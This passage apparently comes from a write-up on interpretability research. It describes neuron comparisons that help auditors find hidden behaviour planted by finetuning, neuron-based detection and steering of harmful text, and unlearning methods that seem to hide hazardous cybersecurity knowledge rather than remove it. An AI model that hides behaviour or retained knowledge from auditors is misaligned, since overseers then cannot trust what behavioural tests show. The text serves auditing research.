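Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, partly because finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A description of a neuron in the original model can therefore remain useful after finetuning changes the model's behaviour.

In tests, neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. This shows that neurons can influence behaviour, but a vector that makes a model write harmful text does not necessarily represent a goal of causing harm.

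They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an auditor who looked only at behaviour could see a model fail the questions and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Comparing a finetuned model with its original is the closest equivalent in this work to moving the cheese and watching which channels change. Moving the cheese changed only the target's location, whereas finetuning can change a model's habits, knowledge and aims at the same time, so a neuron that differs afterwards could reflect a change in any of them.
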